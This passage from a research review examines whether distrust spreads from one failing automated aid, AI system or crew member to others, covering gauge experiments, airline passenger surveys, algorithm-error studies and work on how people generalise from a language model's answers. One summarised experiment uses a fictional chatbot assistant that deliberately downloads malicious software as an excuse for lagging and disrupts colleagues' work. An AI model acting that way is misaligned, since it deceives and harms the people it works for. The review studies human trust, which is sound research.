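*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, comes closer to a direct test. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations and, at the same time, managed an automated collision-avoidance aid. The unreliable automation was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. Jackson reports that a drone with low reliability reduced participants' trust in and use of a perfectly reliable drone, and that operator performance followed the same pattern.

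Keller and Rice's participants already had a tracking task to perform, and the eight-gauge experiment had already compared false alarms with misses, so neither multitasking nor the comparison of errors was the gap in earlier research that Jackson describes. The thesis is more valuable for measuring trust and use together. The gauge experiments inferred trust mainly from whether people followed the aids, whereas Jackson found distrust of the reliable drone in both attitude and behaviour. The thesis also comes from outside the group that ran the gauge experiments, which makes it a more independent check. It is still a single thesis, and its result needs confirmation from a larger published experiment.

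### What do the experiments have in common?

Rice was an author of every gauge experiment described here, and each built on the one before. One advantage is that the task stayed similar while the number of gauges and the kind of error changed. But any peculiarity of the task, such as how the screen presents the aids, could have affected the whole series. The drone experiments only partly reduce that worry, since their participants also monitored several similar machines on a screen.

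Most of this research uses students, who have little experience of the simulated work and little to lose if they misjudge an aid. Experienced operators may behave differently. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment in which 13 fighter pilots did not lose significant trust in reliable drones when another was unreliable, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

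The sessions are also short, so they can show that distrust spreads soon after people meet an unreliable aid, but not whether it lasts through weeks of faultless work by the other aids. Lee found that a fault affects trust over several trials, so an average over a whole session could hide a recovery in trust by the end. Reporting agreement with the perfect aids trial by trial would help. If agreement recovers as their record grows, people are learning, perhaps slowly. The case for a lasting bias is much stronger if agreement stays low despite clear feedback.

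The aids are nearly identical. Each does the same job in the same way, for one of several gauges set side by side. A participant could easily forget which aid made which error, and she has more reason to suspect a shared fault than a driver comparing cruise control with lane keeping. Contagion may therefore be greater between these aids than between functions that do different jobs. The subsystems in Lee and Moray's plant gave operators separate controls to use, not just separate recommendations to judge, which may have made it easier to track how each subsystem performed.

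The faulty aids also fail far more often than most real products do. Lopez and colleagues cite estimates that trust in an aid drops significantly once its reliability falls to somewhere between 70% and 60%. The usual 70% aid is therefore about as unreliable as an aid can be before that drop, and it keeps making errors throughout the session. The driver whose cruise control fails once after a year of good service has seen one serious failure rather than dozens of small ones, and she has a long record for both functions. None of these experiments tests how far her distrust would spread.

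## Do passengers who merely read of a failure lose trust in the rest of the aircraft?

Unlike the operators in the gauge experiments, airline passengers have only the event and the crew's explanation to go on when something fails. In online surveys by Rice and several colleagues, participants imagine a flight, read that something went wrong on it, and rate their trust in other parts of the aircraft. Their ratings fall for many parts besides the one that failed, but it is harder to tell whether the drop is excessive.

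### Oxygen masks that drop by mistake

Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, recruited 98 people from European countries through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. One group read about a four-hour flight on which an alarm sounds and the oxygen masks drop. The pilot then announces that the automation behind the masks failed and that there is no emergency. The other group read about the same flight without the alarm or the masks. Both groups rated their trust in the automation of the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen on a scale from −3 to +3.

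People who read about the failure gave lower ratings overall. Winter and colleagues report that most of the other devices lost nearly as much trust as the masks did, which would put the spillover ratio for those devices close to 1. If the masks had lost far more trust than the rest, the effect of the failure would have depended strongly on the device. This interaction was small and just missed significance (p = .066), but with a sample of 98, a moderate difference between devices could easily go undetected.

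The loss of trust was moderate too. Assuming the groups were about equal in size, the test results imply that the average rating of the five devices was about 0.6 standard deviations lower after the failure.

Rice and colleagues gave the same scenario to 94 Americans and found a much larger loss of trust, about 1.5 standard deviations. The loss also differed greatly between devices. The interaction had a partial eta squared, a common measure of effect size, of 0.29, compared with 0.02 in the European sample. The most likely explanation is that trust fell much more for the masks than for the other devices, so contagion was partial. The same scenario therefore seems to have produced nearly complete contagion in the European sample and partial contagion in the American one, and nothing in the two surveys explains the difference.

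Rice and colleagues then asked 120 American participants to imagine that the low-fuel light came on during a long drive in a rental car, although the tank turned out to be almost full. Participants rated their trust in the fuel light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Average trust was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than in a group that read of no fault, again with a large difference between devices. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation* (Winter, Rice and colleagues, 2016) also reports contagion in both aircraft and rental cars, among 782 participants from the United States and India.

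### From the masks to the chief executive

People often blame a person when automation fails. In a master's thesis, *System Wide Trust Contagion Effect*, Mehta (2015) therefore asked whether distrust spreads from a failed device to the people who run a flight. Participants read about either a failed device or an uneventful flight and rated the people involved.

Mehta and Rice tested this in *System Wide Trust* (2016) with 392 people, half from the United States and half from India. They used the oxygen-mask scenario and measured trust in the same five devices, as well as in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the mechanics and the airline's chief executive. Trust fell in the four devices that had not failed and in the people, including the chief executive.

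Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, tested the opposite direction with 400 people from the same two countries. In their scenario, the aircraft descends unexpectedly, and the pilot admits an error and says he will correct it. Participants then trusted the other people and all five devices less. The pilot's mistake did not make the automation look better by contrast.

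Both papers give the correlation, r, between reading about the failure and trusting whatever had not failed. If half of each country's participants read each version, the size of the correlation converts to a fall in standard deviations:

fall = 2r / √(1 − r²)

For example, the correlation for Americans and the four working devices had a magnitude of 0.524, which corresponds to a fall of 1.23. The table shows all eight results.

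| What failed | Participants | Fall in trust in sound devices | Fall in trust in people who had not erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | American | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Oxygen masks | Indian | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Pilot | American | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Pilot | Indian | 0.54 | 0.76 |

In both countries, the masks' failure did more damage to trust in devices, and the pilot's error did more damage to trust in people. The differences are modest, but the researchers' tests confirm that the size of the fall in trust depended on whether participants were rating devices or people. Mehta and Rice conclude that passengers treat the devices and people on a flight as parts of one system, but the table suggests that passengers still distinguish between them to some extent. That distinction is reasonable, because a pilot's error is better evidence about the co-pilot, who trained in the same way, than about the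 landing gear.

Americans lost more trust than Indians in every comparison. Mehta and Rice attribute this to culture. They cite an index of individualism on which the United States scores 91 and India 48, and suggest that people in collectivist societies learn to trust without question. Participants' ratings of how they felt about the flight are evidence against another explanation, that Americans simply give more extreme ratings. If that were the only difference, both American averages should be further from zero than the Indian averages by the same factor. Instead, the American average was 1.1 times the Indian one without a failure (1.16 against 1.03) and 2.5 times with one (−1.30 against −0.51).

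That doesn't prove culture is the cause. The Indians and Americans who take paid surveys may differ in how often they fly or how carefully they read an English text, and careless reading would shrink the difference between the two versions of the story. With only two countries, researchers can't separate the effect of individualism from the effects of other differences between the countries.

### Do feelings explain the loss?

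Mehta and Rice also tested whether emotion explains the loss of trust. They used mediation analysis, which measures how much of the link between a cause and an effect remains after accounting for a possible intermediate step, in this case feelings about the flight. Among Americans, the link between the failure and trust in the devices that had not failed shrank from −0.52 to −0.13 and was no longer significant. Among Indians, it shrank from −0.35 to −0.18 but remained significant. The links between the failure and trust in people also became insignificant, though only narrowly among Indians. The later study of the pilot's error gave broadly similar results, and both papers conclude that participants based their trust on emotion.

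The mediation analysis does not establish that bad feelings caused the loss of trust, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about the failure but not how they felt. A passenger might infer from the mask failure that the airline neglects maintenance, trust the flaps less, and feel worse about the flight as a result. Her answers would fit the analysis as well as those of someone who panicked and then rated everything lower.

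Rice and colleagues tested which kinds of people lose the most trust. For each participant who read about a failure, they subtracted the person's rating from the average rating in the group without a failure. They then tried to predict this loss from gender, ethnicity, age, income, education, flying habits, fear of flying, experience and knowledge of automation, and how negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail. Only the last was a significant predictor. It accounted for 16% of the variation in lost trust for the masks and 21% for the other devices. In the rental car, the figures were 15% and 18%.

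The same predictor, negative feelings, emerged in both surveys, which is reassuring because a search through a dozen candidates will often turn up one by chance. But negative feelings predicted the loss of trust in the failed device almost as well as the loss in the others, so they seem to identify people who react strongly to failures in general. We can therefore learn little from this about contagion itself. To find out whose distrust spreads most widely, researchers would need to predict the difference between the two losses.

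Another problem is that Rice and colleagues calculate lost trust by subtracting every participant's rating from the same average, so someone who would have rated the flaps at −1 on any flight appears to have lost a great deal of trust. They may therefore have found people who dislike automation rather than people who lost trust because of the failure. They could check this by testing whether negative feelings also predict low ratings in the group that did not read about a failure.

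They also conclude that contagion occurs regardless of gender, age or income. But only about 49 people read about the masks failing, and a sample of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more than 40% of the time, so modest differences between groups of passengers may well exist.

### Could the passengers be right?

Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" for passengers to assume that the failed device is related to the others. But participants are never told that the devices are independent, and they have no record of how the flaps or landing gear have performed on this aircraft. They are therefore in much the same position as the owner of a new car, for whom some general wariness is justified.

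They can also easily imagine a common cause. The same airline maintains every device on the aircraft, and an airline that lets its oxygen masks fail may neglect other things. Mehta and Rice come close to this argument when they suggest that trust in the chief executive may have fallen because passengers hold that person responsible for the airline's safety culture. That culture would also affect how well the mechanics maintain the landing gear, so the masks' failure is some evidence about both the culture and the landing gear.

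The story gives passengers another reason for doubt. Oxygen masks are supposed to drop when the cabin loses pressure. The pilot says this was a false alarm, but a passenger may doubt that he is right or that he would tell her if the danger were real. If she thinks there is even a small chance of a real emergency, she should worry about the rest of the aircraft, and her distrust would then come from the possibility that the masks had worked as intended.

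None of this shows that trust should fall by more than one standard deviation. Serious failures on airliners are rare, and most people know it, so one false alarm should barely change how dependable the landing gear seems. Researchers can't tell from ratings whether the fall is too large, but they could ask participants how many landings in a million they expect to go wrong because of the gear. They could also tell half the participants that the masks share no parts, power supply or maintenance crew with the other devices, and see whether trust in the landing gear still fell. A later replication did measure how closely related people thought the devices' functions were.

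### What might the questionnaire add?

Some of the fall in trust may come from how the surveys ask about it. Each participant read only one version of the story, so none could see that the researchers were comparing a failure with an uneventful flight. But someone who has just read that the masks failed may assume she is being asked about the flaps because the two are connected. The list of devices might instead reduce the fall, by reminding her that the flaps and the masks are different things. Asking each person about a single device would avoid both problems.

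Participants may also have filled in the list without much thought. Someone who rates the masks −2 and repeats that rating for every other device produces a spillover ratio of 1 without having considered the flaps. Mehta and colleagues report scores of 0.87 to 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a person's answers to different questions move together. For ten ratings, that implies an average correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 between any two. They take this as a sign that the questionnaire is reliable, but it could equally mean that participants rated the flight as a whole or repeated one answer down the page. The scores were also high in the group that read of no failure, so much of the similarity between ratings exists even without a failure.

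A more serious weakness is that the comparison group read about an uneventful flight. The other group read about both a failed device and a frightening event, and either could have lowered their ratings. A better comparison would be an equally alarming flight on which every device works, such as one with violent turbulence. If trust in the flaps fell just as far after turbulence, the fall would reflect fear of the flight rather than contagion from a failed device. This comparison would also test the emotional explanation more directly than the mediation analyses do.

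Finally, participants rated an imaginary flight, and some may never have flown. Rice and colleagues reply that staging such failures on real flights would be virtually impossible for ethical and practical reasons, which is fair. They also expect no major differences between ratings and behaviour, because researchers first found contagion in behaviour. But in those experiments, students decided whether to follow the advice of nearly identical aids, and a passenger has no such decision to make about equipment such as the flaps.

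A passenger who reads of a failure can book with another airline next time. Surveys by Winter and colleagues and by Mehta and Rice suggest that passengers might do so, but none measured whether they would. Researchers could offer participants a real choice between travel vouchers for two airlines after they read about a fault on one airline's aircraft, or examine bookings after a widely reported false alarm. Passengers who switched might distrust only the airline's maintenance or crew, so researchers would also have to ask them about each device to find out whether they had come to distrust the landing gear.

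## Do people generalise more widely from an AI's errors than from a person's?

In the experiments described so far, everything people judged belonged to one system, such as a panel of gauges or a single flight. Distrust could also spread from one AI system to others that different organisations build and run. It could spread within a single AI model too, which may draft letters, solve equations and answer medical questions without a separate component for each. Several researchers have tested whether AI is a special case by comparing what people infer from an AI's mistake with what they infer from a person's.

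### From one state's algorithm to another's

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, participants read the same story about an error in a public service, made by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about an algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm in another state was to make similar errors, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The others rated a person in that state.

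The first story was based on news that an algorithm used by Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. The 205 participants rated the algorithm in Kentucky 5.32 on average and the person in Kentucky 4.84, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues found almost the same difference among 300 people who matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity (0.35), and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology (0.34).

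One explanation is that people see algorithms as a group of outsiders who are much alike, but know that humans vary. In a study of 502 people, participants agreed more strongly that algorithms doing this kind of work are alike (5.60 on a seven-point scale) than that people doing it are alike (4.46). This belief accounted statistically for about 70% of the difference in expected errors. Knowing more about AI did not reduce the difference.

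As with the passengers' feelings, this kind of analysis can't show that the belief caused the ratings, so Longoni and colleagues changed the belief directly. In another group of 403 participants, they told some that each state relies on different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. Others read an equivalent statement about people, and the rest read no statement.

| What participants read about similarity | Expected errors by another algorithm | Expected errors by another person |
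|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| They have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The statement lowered the algorithm's rating by 0.64 points and left the person's almost unchanged. The remaining difference between the two ratings was not significant.

Human oversight also seemed to reduce generalisation. When the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision, participants rated errors at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm on its own and 4.60 for a person. But participants may simply have expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which would lower the rating even if they generalised from the first failure just as much.

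The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, the ratings can't show how far trust fell, and some of the difference may exist because people already expected more errors from algorithms. Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out in several studies by stating that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, but they didn't give separate figures for algorithms and people. The study about contractors is more convincing, because participants who already thought badly of all algorithms should have continued to do so after learning that the algorithms differ.

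The same study casts doubt on the claim in the paper's subtitle that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. Participants had no way of knowing this until the researchers told them, and those who were told lowered their ratings. Some extra caution about the algorithm is reasonable because two states can buy the same program, which isn't possible with a clerk. Suppose an ordinary program gets 35% of cases wrong and the faulty one 70%. Someone who sees a 20% chance that the second state bought the faulty program should expect that state's program to get 42% wrong (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 35).

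This caution could still cost families money. In one study, 201 parents and expectant parents rated how likely they would be to apply for family benefits if they needed them, from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). Those who had read about a faulty algorithm said they were less likely to apply (3.97 on average) than those who had read about a person (2.93). These are stated intentions, but a family that needed benefits and didn't apply would lose money because of an error in another state.

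### Does one AI's misconduct damage the reputation of all AIs?

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) includes the comparison group that the government studies lack. In the first of its two preregistered experiments, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts everyone else's work. In the other, it downloads ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and such assistants in general, were to act immorally.

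The misconduct raised this rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, by 1.19 points for chatbot assistants in general and by 0.82 points for human assistants in general. People therefore generalised from both, but the difference between the two increases was not significant (p = .07), so the experiment does not show that they generalise more from a chatbot's misconduct than from a person's.

The second experiment, with 684 people, did find a difference. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The rating of AIs rose by 1.10 points after an AI's misconduct. The rating of humans rose by 0.10 after a person's, and that increase was not significant. Dividing each figure by the change in Ezal's rating gives the equivalent of a spillover ratio, 0.39 for the AI and 0.03 for the human.

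Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and, like Longoni and colleagues, suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. But participants have known other humans all their lives, so they learn little about humanity from one more saboteur. They also had a lower opinion of humans already. When Ezal did nothing wrong, they rated the likelihood of immoral acts at 4.05 for humans and 2.51 for AIs. After an AI's sabotage, the rating for AIs rose only to 3.61, so participants still thought AIs less likely than humans to behave badly. The first experiment is the fairer test of whether people judge AIs by a harsher standard, because it compared groups of similar breadth.

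Both experiments are also about moral character. A user may trust a chatbot never to sabotage her work and still doubt its arithmetic. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the experiment on competence that most closely matches the gauge experiments. The participants, unlike the readers of news stories, used several algorithms themselves for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, they became less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated.

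A person's error may not lower trust in an AI in the same way. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a technician supported by AI. The technician's error reduced trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the team. On the imagined flights, however, the pilot's error clearly reduced trust in the aircraft's devices. A study of 219 people could miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as those in the flight studies.

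### From one answer to a model's other abilities

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt almost any task put into words. Nobody can test it on all of them, so users guess from a few answers where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It maps a question and the model's answer to the person's belief that the model will answer some other question correctly.

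To measure this, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how the model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then searched for pairs that did change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 examples in total.

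After one answer, people therefore generalise selectively rather than judging a language model good or bad as a whole. They do this consistently enough for a statistical model to predict, from the text of two questions, when an answer to one will change their expectations about the other. However, each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate, and the models were hypothetical and unnamed. A string of errors from a product people rely on might have a broader effect.

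Selective generalisation can still mislead people. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model at least as good as another on every question can do worse in use, because people choose which questions to give it. In their example, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who judges the first model correctly gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. If she concludes that the second can do all mathematics and uses it equally for the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues found the same problem when they applied their statistical model of people's inferences to real language models. Where mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would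 choose for them, because people became overconfident after a short interaction.

### Failing at what people find easy

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, a habit they call human projection. The difficulty of a task affects how strongly a failure indicates low ability. Suppose that a strong student fails 1% of easy problems and a weak one 20%, while on hard problems they fail 60% and 90%. Failing an easy problem multiplies the odds that a student is weak by 20, but failing a hard one multiplies them by only 1.5. This reasoning is sound for students but misleads people when they apply it to a machine whose failures are unrelated to what humans find easy.

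In their model, the difficulty that a person perceives is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the machine by which tasks are difficult for it. If λ is 1, she judges it entirely as she would a human.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right in August 2023, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems whether humans found them easy or hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

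Participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve one hard problem, saw it succeed or fail at another problem, and estimated the chance again. Other participants did the same for a randomly chosen person. As predicted, failing an easy problem lowered estimates more than failing a hard one. Humans failed about 9% of the easy problems and 77% of the hard ones, and over that range the regression results imply that an easy failure lowered estimates for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one.

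For a person, the corresponding figure is about 11 points. The type of failure therefore seemed to matter less when participants judged the AI, although both estimates are imprecise and the difference could be due to chance. People seem to apply the same rule to an AI as to a person, but more weakly, even though the rule doesn't suit a machine. They don't appear to hold easy mistakes against an AI more than against a person. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection may come from users' limited information and need not be a simple bias.

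In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either an AI or a human and saw whether each choice succeeded. The human solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of 59 participants ended up choosing the AI for both easy and hard problems. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 15% of 58 did. In an earlier sample of 309, this share was also lower with the black box, but the black box did not lead more people to the best policy.

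Here the mistake was too much trust. Someone who believes that one ability underlies an AI's performance on every task concludes that an AI that beats humans at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. The same belief can produce too little trust, and Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why this distrust may last. A user who gives the AI no tasks never sees it succeed, so nothing corrects even a very pessimistic belief. Contagion may last for the same reason, since a driver who switches off her lane keeping after the cruise control fails no longer sees the lane keeping work.

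### Mistakes that no parent would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to one on a stored list, with answers that people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives sound advice about something else. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might plausibly make the first mistake.

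In July and August 2024, 905 parents and expectant parents each read five real exchanges with Dewey, three with helpful answers followed by two with useless ones. For one group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that other parents had judged fairly reasonable. For the same questions, the other group saw equally useless but much stranger answers. After each exchange, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly, and the researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

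The strange answers reduced this estimate by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and reduced rated trust by 75% more. They also affected behaviour. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, and 39% of those who had seen strange answers chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange answers (about 6 people) used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15 people). This last difference is statistically significant (p = .045), but the numbers of users are small.

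Dreyfuss and Raux regard the larger loss of trust as a mistake because the answers in each pair were equally useless. But equally useless answers can differ as evidence. A parent who doesn't know how Dewey works may reasonably think that a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food will misread many other questions. If three helpful answers in a row had raised her estimate of the chatbot's reliability too high, a larger fall could even make it more accurate. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether parents would have forgiven a person for the same strange answer.

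### Is this the same effect as contagion between gauges?

People seem to generalise more from one AI to another than from one person to another when they know little about the second system beyond the label "AI" or "algorithm". The government studies support this best, with differences mostly between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gauge experiments are stronger evidence of bias, because their participants could watch the other aids work. Someone who reads about the Arkansas system has no record of how the Kentucky one performs, just as the airline passengers had none for the landing gear.

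A shared cause is also more plausible for AI errors than for human ones. Two AI products may run on the same model, come from the same maker or share only the label "AI". If they share a model, one product's failure is a good reason to doubt the other, to the extent that their functions depend on that model. A shared maker is weaker evidence, and the label alone is weaker still. None of these experiments varies the three separately. To do so, researchers could tell some participants that two products use the same model and others that the products have different makers and models, then show both groups one product failing and the other succeeding ten times. If the second group still lost trust in the working product, the label would be the most likely explanation.

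The word "contagion" fits less well when one model does everything, because ChatGPT's failure at one mathematics problem is evidence about its ability to solve the next, just as the household robot's failure at one task was evidence about its ability to do others. Dreyfuss and Raux could still show where people's trust was misplaced, because they knew how often ChatGPT solved each kind of problem.

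The AI systems in this research are also old or imaginary. The news stories about government algorithms date from 2018 to 2020, and the office chatbot was made up. Far more capable models have replaced ChatGPT 3.5 since August 2023, so its errors are a poor guide to what users see now. People who use newer models every day may know better which tasks these models fail at. They may also see failures so rarely that each one surprises them more.

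## Why does distrust spread in some settings and not in others?

Distrust spread between gauges on a panel and between devices on an imagined flight, but not between the subsystems of Lee and Moray's plant. Several later experiments also found little or no contagion. Lopez and colleagues point out that no theory predicts which result to expect, but the literature suggests four explanations, which lead to different predictions.

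| Explanation | Contagion should be strong when | Contagion should be weak when |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary of the system | users see the parts as one system | users see the parts as separate systems |
| Similarity and relatedness | the parts look alike or work together | the parts do different, unconnected jobs |
| Workload and lack of choice | users are busy and have to use the aids | users have time and can do the task by hand |
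| Inexperience | users are new to the system | users know how well each part has worked |

The gauge experiments can't distinguish between these four explanations. Most of their participants were students new to the task, who had little time and were judging nearly identical aids on a single screen, and all four explanations predict contagion under those conditions. Studies of settings where the explanations make different predictions are more informative.

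### Where does "the system" end?

One explanation is that distrust spreads only within what the user regards as one system. A driver who thinks of her car as a single machine would see a cruise control failure as a failure of the car, and so would trust its lane keeping less. If she thought of the two aids as separate products in the same car, she would lose trust only in the cruise control.

Muir and Moray's result fits this well, since distrust did not spread beyond one component. Longoni and colleagues' result also fits, since people expected fewer errors from a second state's algorithm after learning that the states use different contractors. The airline passengers seem to have drawn a very wide boundary that included both the landing gear and the chief executive.

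Robot swarms are an extreme case, because a user sees hundreds of robots as one thing. The robots coordinate by reacting to their nearest neighbours, not by following individual commands. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how many of a swarm's robots stopped working properly and asked people online how willing they would be to rely on the swarm. People were less willing when more robots had degraded, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets the swarm found. Participants also thought more degraded swarms explored less efficiently and held together less well.

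Capiola and colleagues take this as support for system-wide trust. But participants rated the whole swarm, so the ratings don't show whether they lost trust in the robots that still worked. A swarm with half its robots out of action has fewer in reserve for the next search, even if it found as many targets as before, and a sensible user would take that into account.

*Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues), an earlier laboratory experiment, found no reliable effect. In the experiment, 23 people each completed six three-minute searches with a swarm of 256 simulated robots. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and participants could then change the swarm's direction once. They earned ten cents for every target found.

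The swarm's average trustworthiness rating was 3.67 out of 5 when 5% of the robots had degraded and 3.09 when half had. This difference is modest given how many more robots had degraded, and the effect of degradation was not statistically significant. But the pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculate that their sample could reliably detect an effect only if degradation explained at least 5% of the variation in ratings. In their data it explained 4%, so the experiment doesn't contradict the online study.

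The boundary explanation can fit almost any result. Researchers can say that participants saw one system whenever distrust spreads, and several whenever it doesn't. To avoid this circularity, they would have to ask participants, before anything fails, which parts belong together, and then check whether distrust stops at the boundaries participants described.

### Are the parts similar, or do they work together?

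Two parts are similar if they look alike or do the same kind of job. They are functionally related if they work together or if one depends on the other. Similar parts may share a design flaw, and related parts can pass a fault along, so either relationship could justify some loss of trust in one part when the other fails. If contagion depends on these relationships, it should decline gradually as parts become less similar or less related, whereas a strict boundary would make it drop suddenly.

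A later replication of Mehta and colleagues' survey about the pilot's error tested this. It extended the list to six crew members and six automated components, and measured how related and how similar people judged them to be. Both measures predicted how far trust fell, but they were so closely correlated that it was hard to tell from the data which one mattered.

The effects of similarity and relatedness on trust are hard to separate when the two are correlated. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and overcoming that takes more than five times as much data. Comparing pairs of parts that have mainly one property or the other would help more than a larger sample. The reading lights above two distant seats are similar but hardly related, while a fuel pump and an engine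 are closely related but not similar. If a failed fuel pump lowered trust in the engine more than one failed reading light lowered trust in another, relatedness would be the better explanation.

The result suggests that passengers distinguish between parts, since they lost more trust in some than in others for reasons that make sense. But people's judgments of relatedness may partly follow from their distrust. Someone who has already decided that the whole flight is badly run may say that everything on it is connected.

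Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, varied how similar the parts were while keeping their performance the same. In the last of her four experiments, about 300 people searched video clips of an office building for terrorists, bombs and unconscious civilians. Two advisers recommended what to report, and each was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Participants believed the advisers were two people, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. Ross expected a poor adviser to damage trust in a good one most when both were robots of the same type, less when the robots differed and least when the advisers were people.

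Across all three versions, the average trust rating for a 95% adviser was 7.07 when its partner was equally good and 6.84 when its partner was poor, a difference that was not significant. The poor partner's own rating was 1.04 points lower than a good partner's, so the difference, taken at face value, gives a spillover ratio of about 0.22.

However, the good adviser was rated lower beside a poor partner only when the advisers were robots. The difference was about 0.65 points for robots of different types (6.64 against 7.29) and, as the overall averages imply, about 0.6 points for robots of the same type. With human advisers, the rating was higher beside a poor partner. Participants therefore seem to have treated the two robots in much the same way whether or not they were the same type, which is evidence against similarity as the main cause. With only about 33 people in each group, the study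 could have missed a moderate difference between same-type and different-type pairs.

The study with the least similar parts is *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Participants supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. The automation for one task, which involved animals, became less reliable in the second of three blocks. Trust fell only for that task, and an attempt to repair it before the third block did not work.

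Both the similarity and boundary explanations predict this. But Atchley writes that problems with the coding of another task, which involved dials, "compromised the findings". If one of the comparison tasks was faulty, we can't tell clearly from the ratings whether distrust would have spread to it. The thesis is a reason to repeat the experiment, but only weak evidence that distrust spreads less between different functions.

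Similarity alone can't explain the other results either. An oxygen mask has little in common with a flap or a video screen, yet passengers who read about failed masks also trusted the flaps and screens less. Lopez and colleagues' four smart-home rooms all performed the same function, adjusting the lights, but a failure in one did not lower trust in the others.

### Are the users too busy to tell the parts apart?

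Tracking each aid's reliability separately takes attention, so a busy operator may rely on one general impression of them all. She may also be unable to check an aid by doing its job herself, so she learns little about which aids deserve her trust.

In a 2020 review, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?*, Lopez and Pak noted that studies that found contagion tended to give people little freedom to decide how and when to use an aid ("decisional freedom"). In their later paper, Lopez and colleagues add that time limits, a difficult main task and a second task can make complete dependence on automation seem the only way to keep up. In their own study, participants adjusted the lights at their own pace and could do so by hand. These participants used automation on fewer than half the trials and rated their confidence in managing without it above 90 out of 100.

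Lopez and colleagues suggest that people with little freedom may be able to form only system-wide trust, while people with more freedom can form either system-wide or component-specific trust. This idea is hard to test with easy tasks, because any result would be consistent with it. Only component-specific trust among people who are busy and have little choice would count against it.

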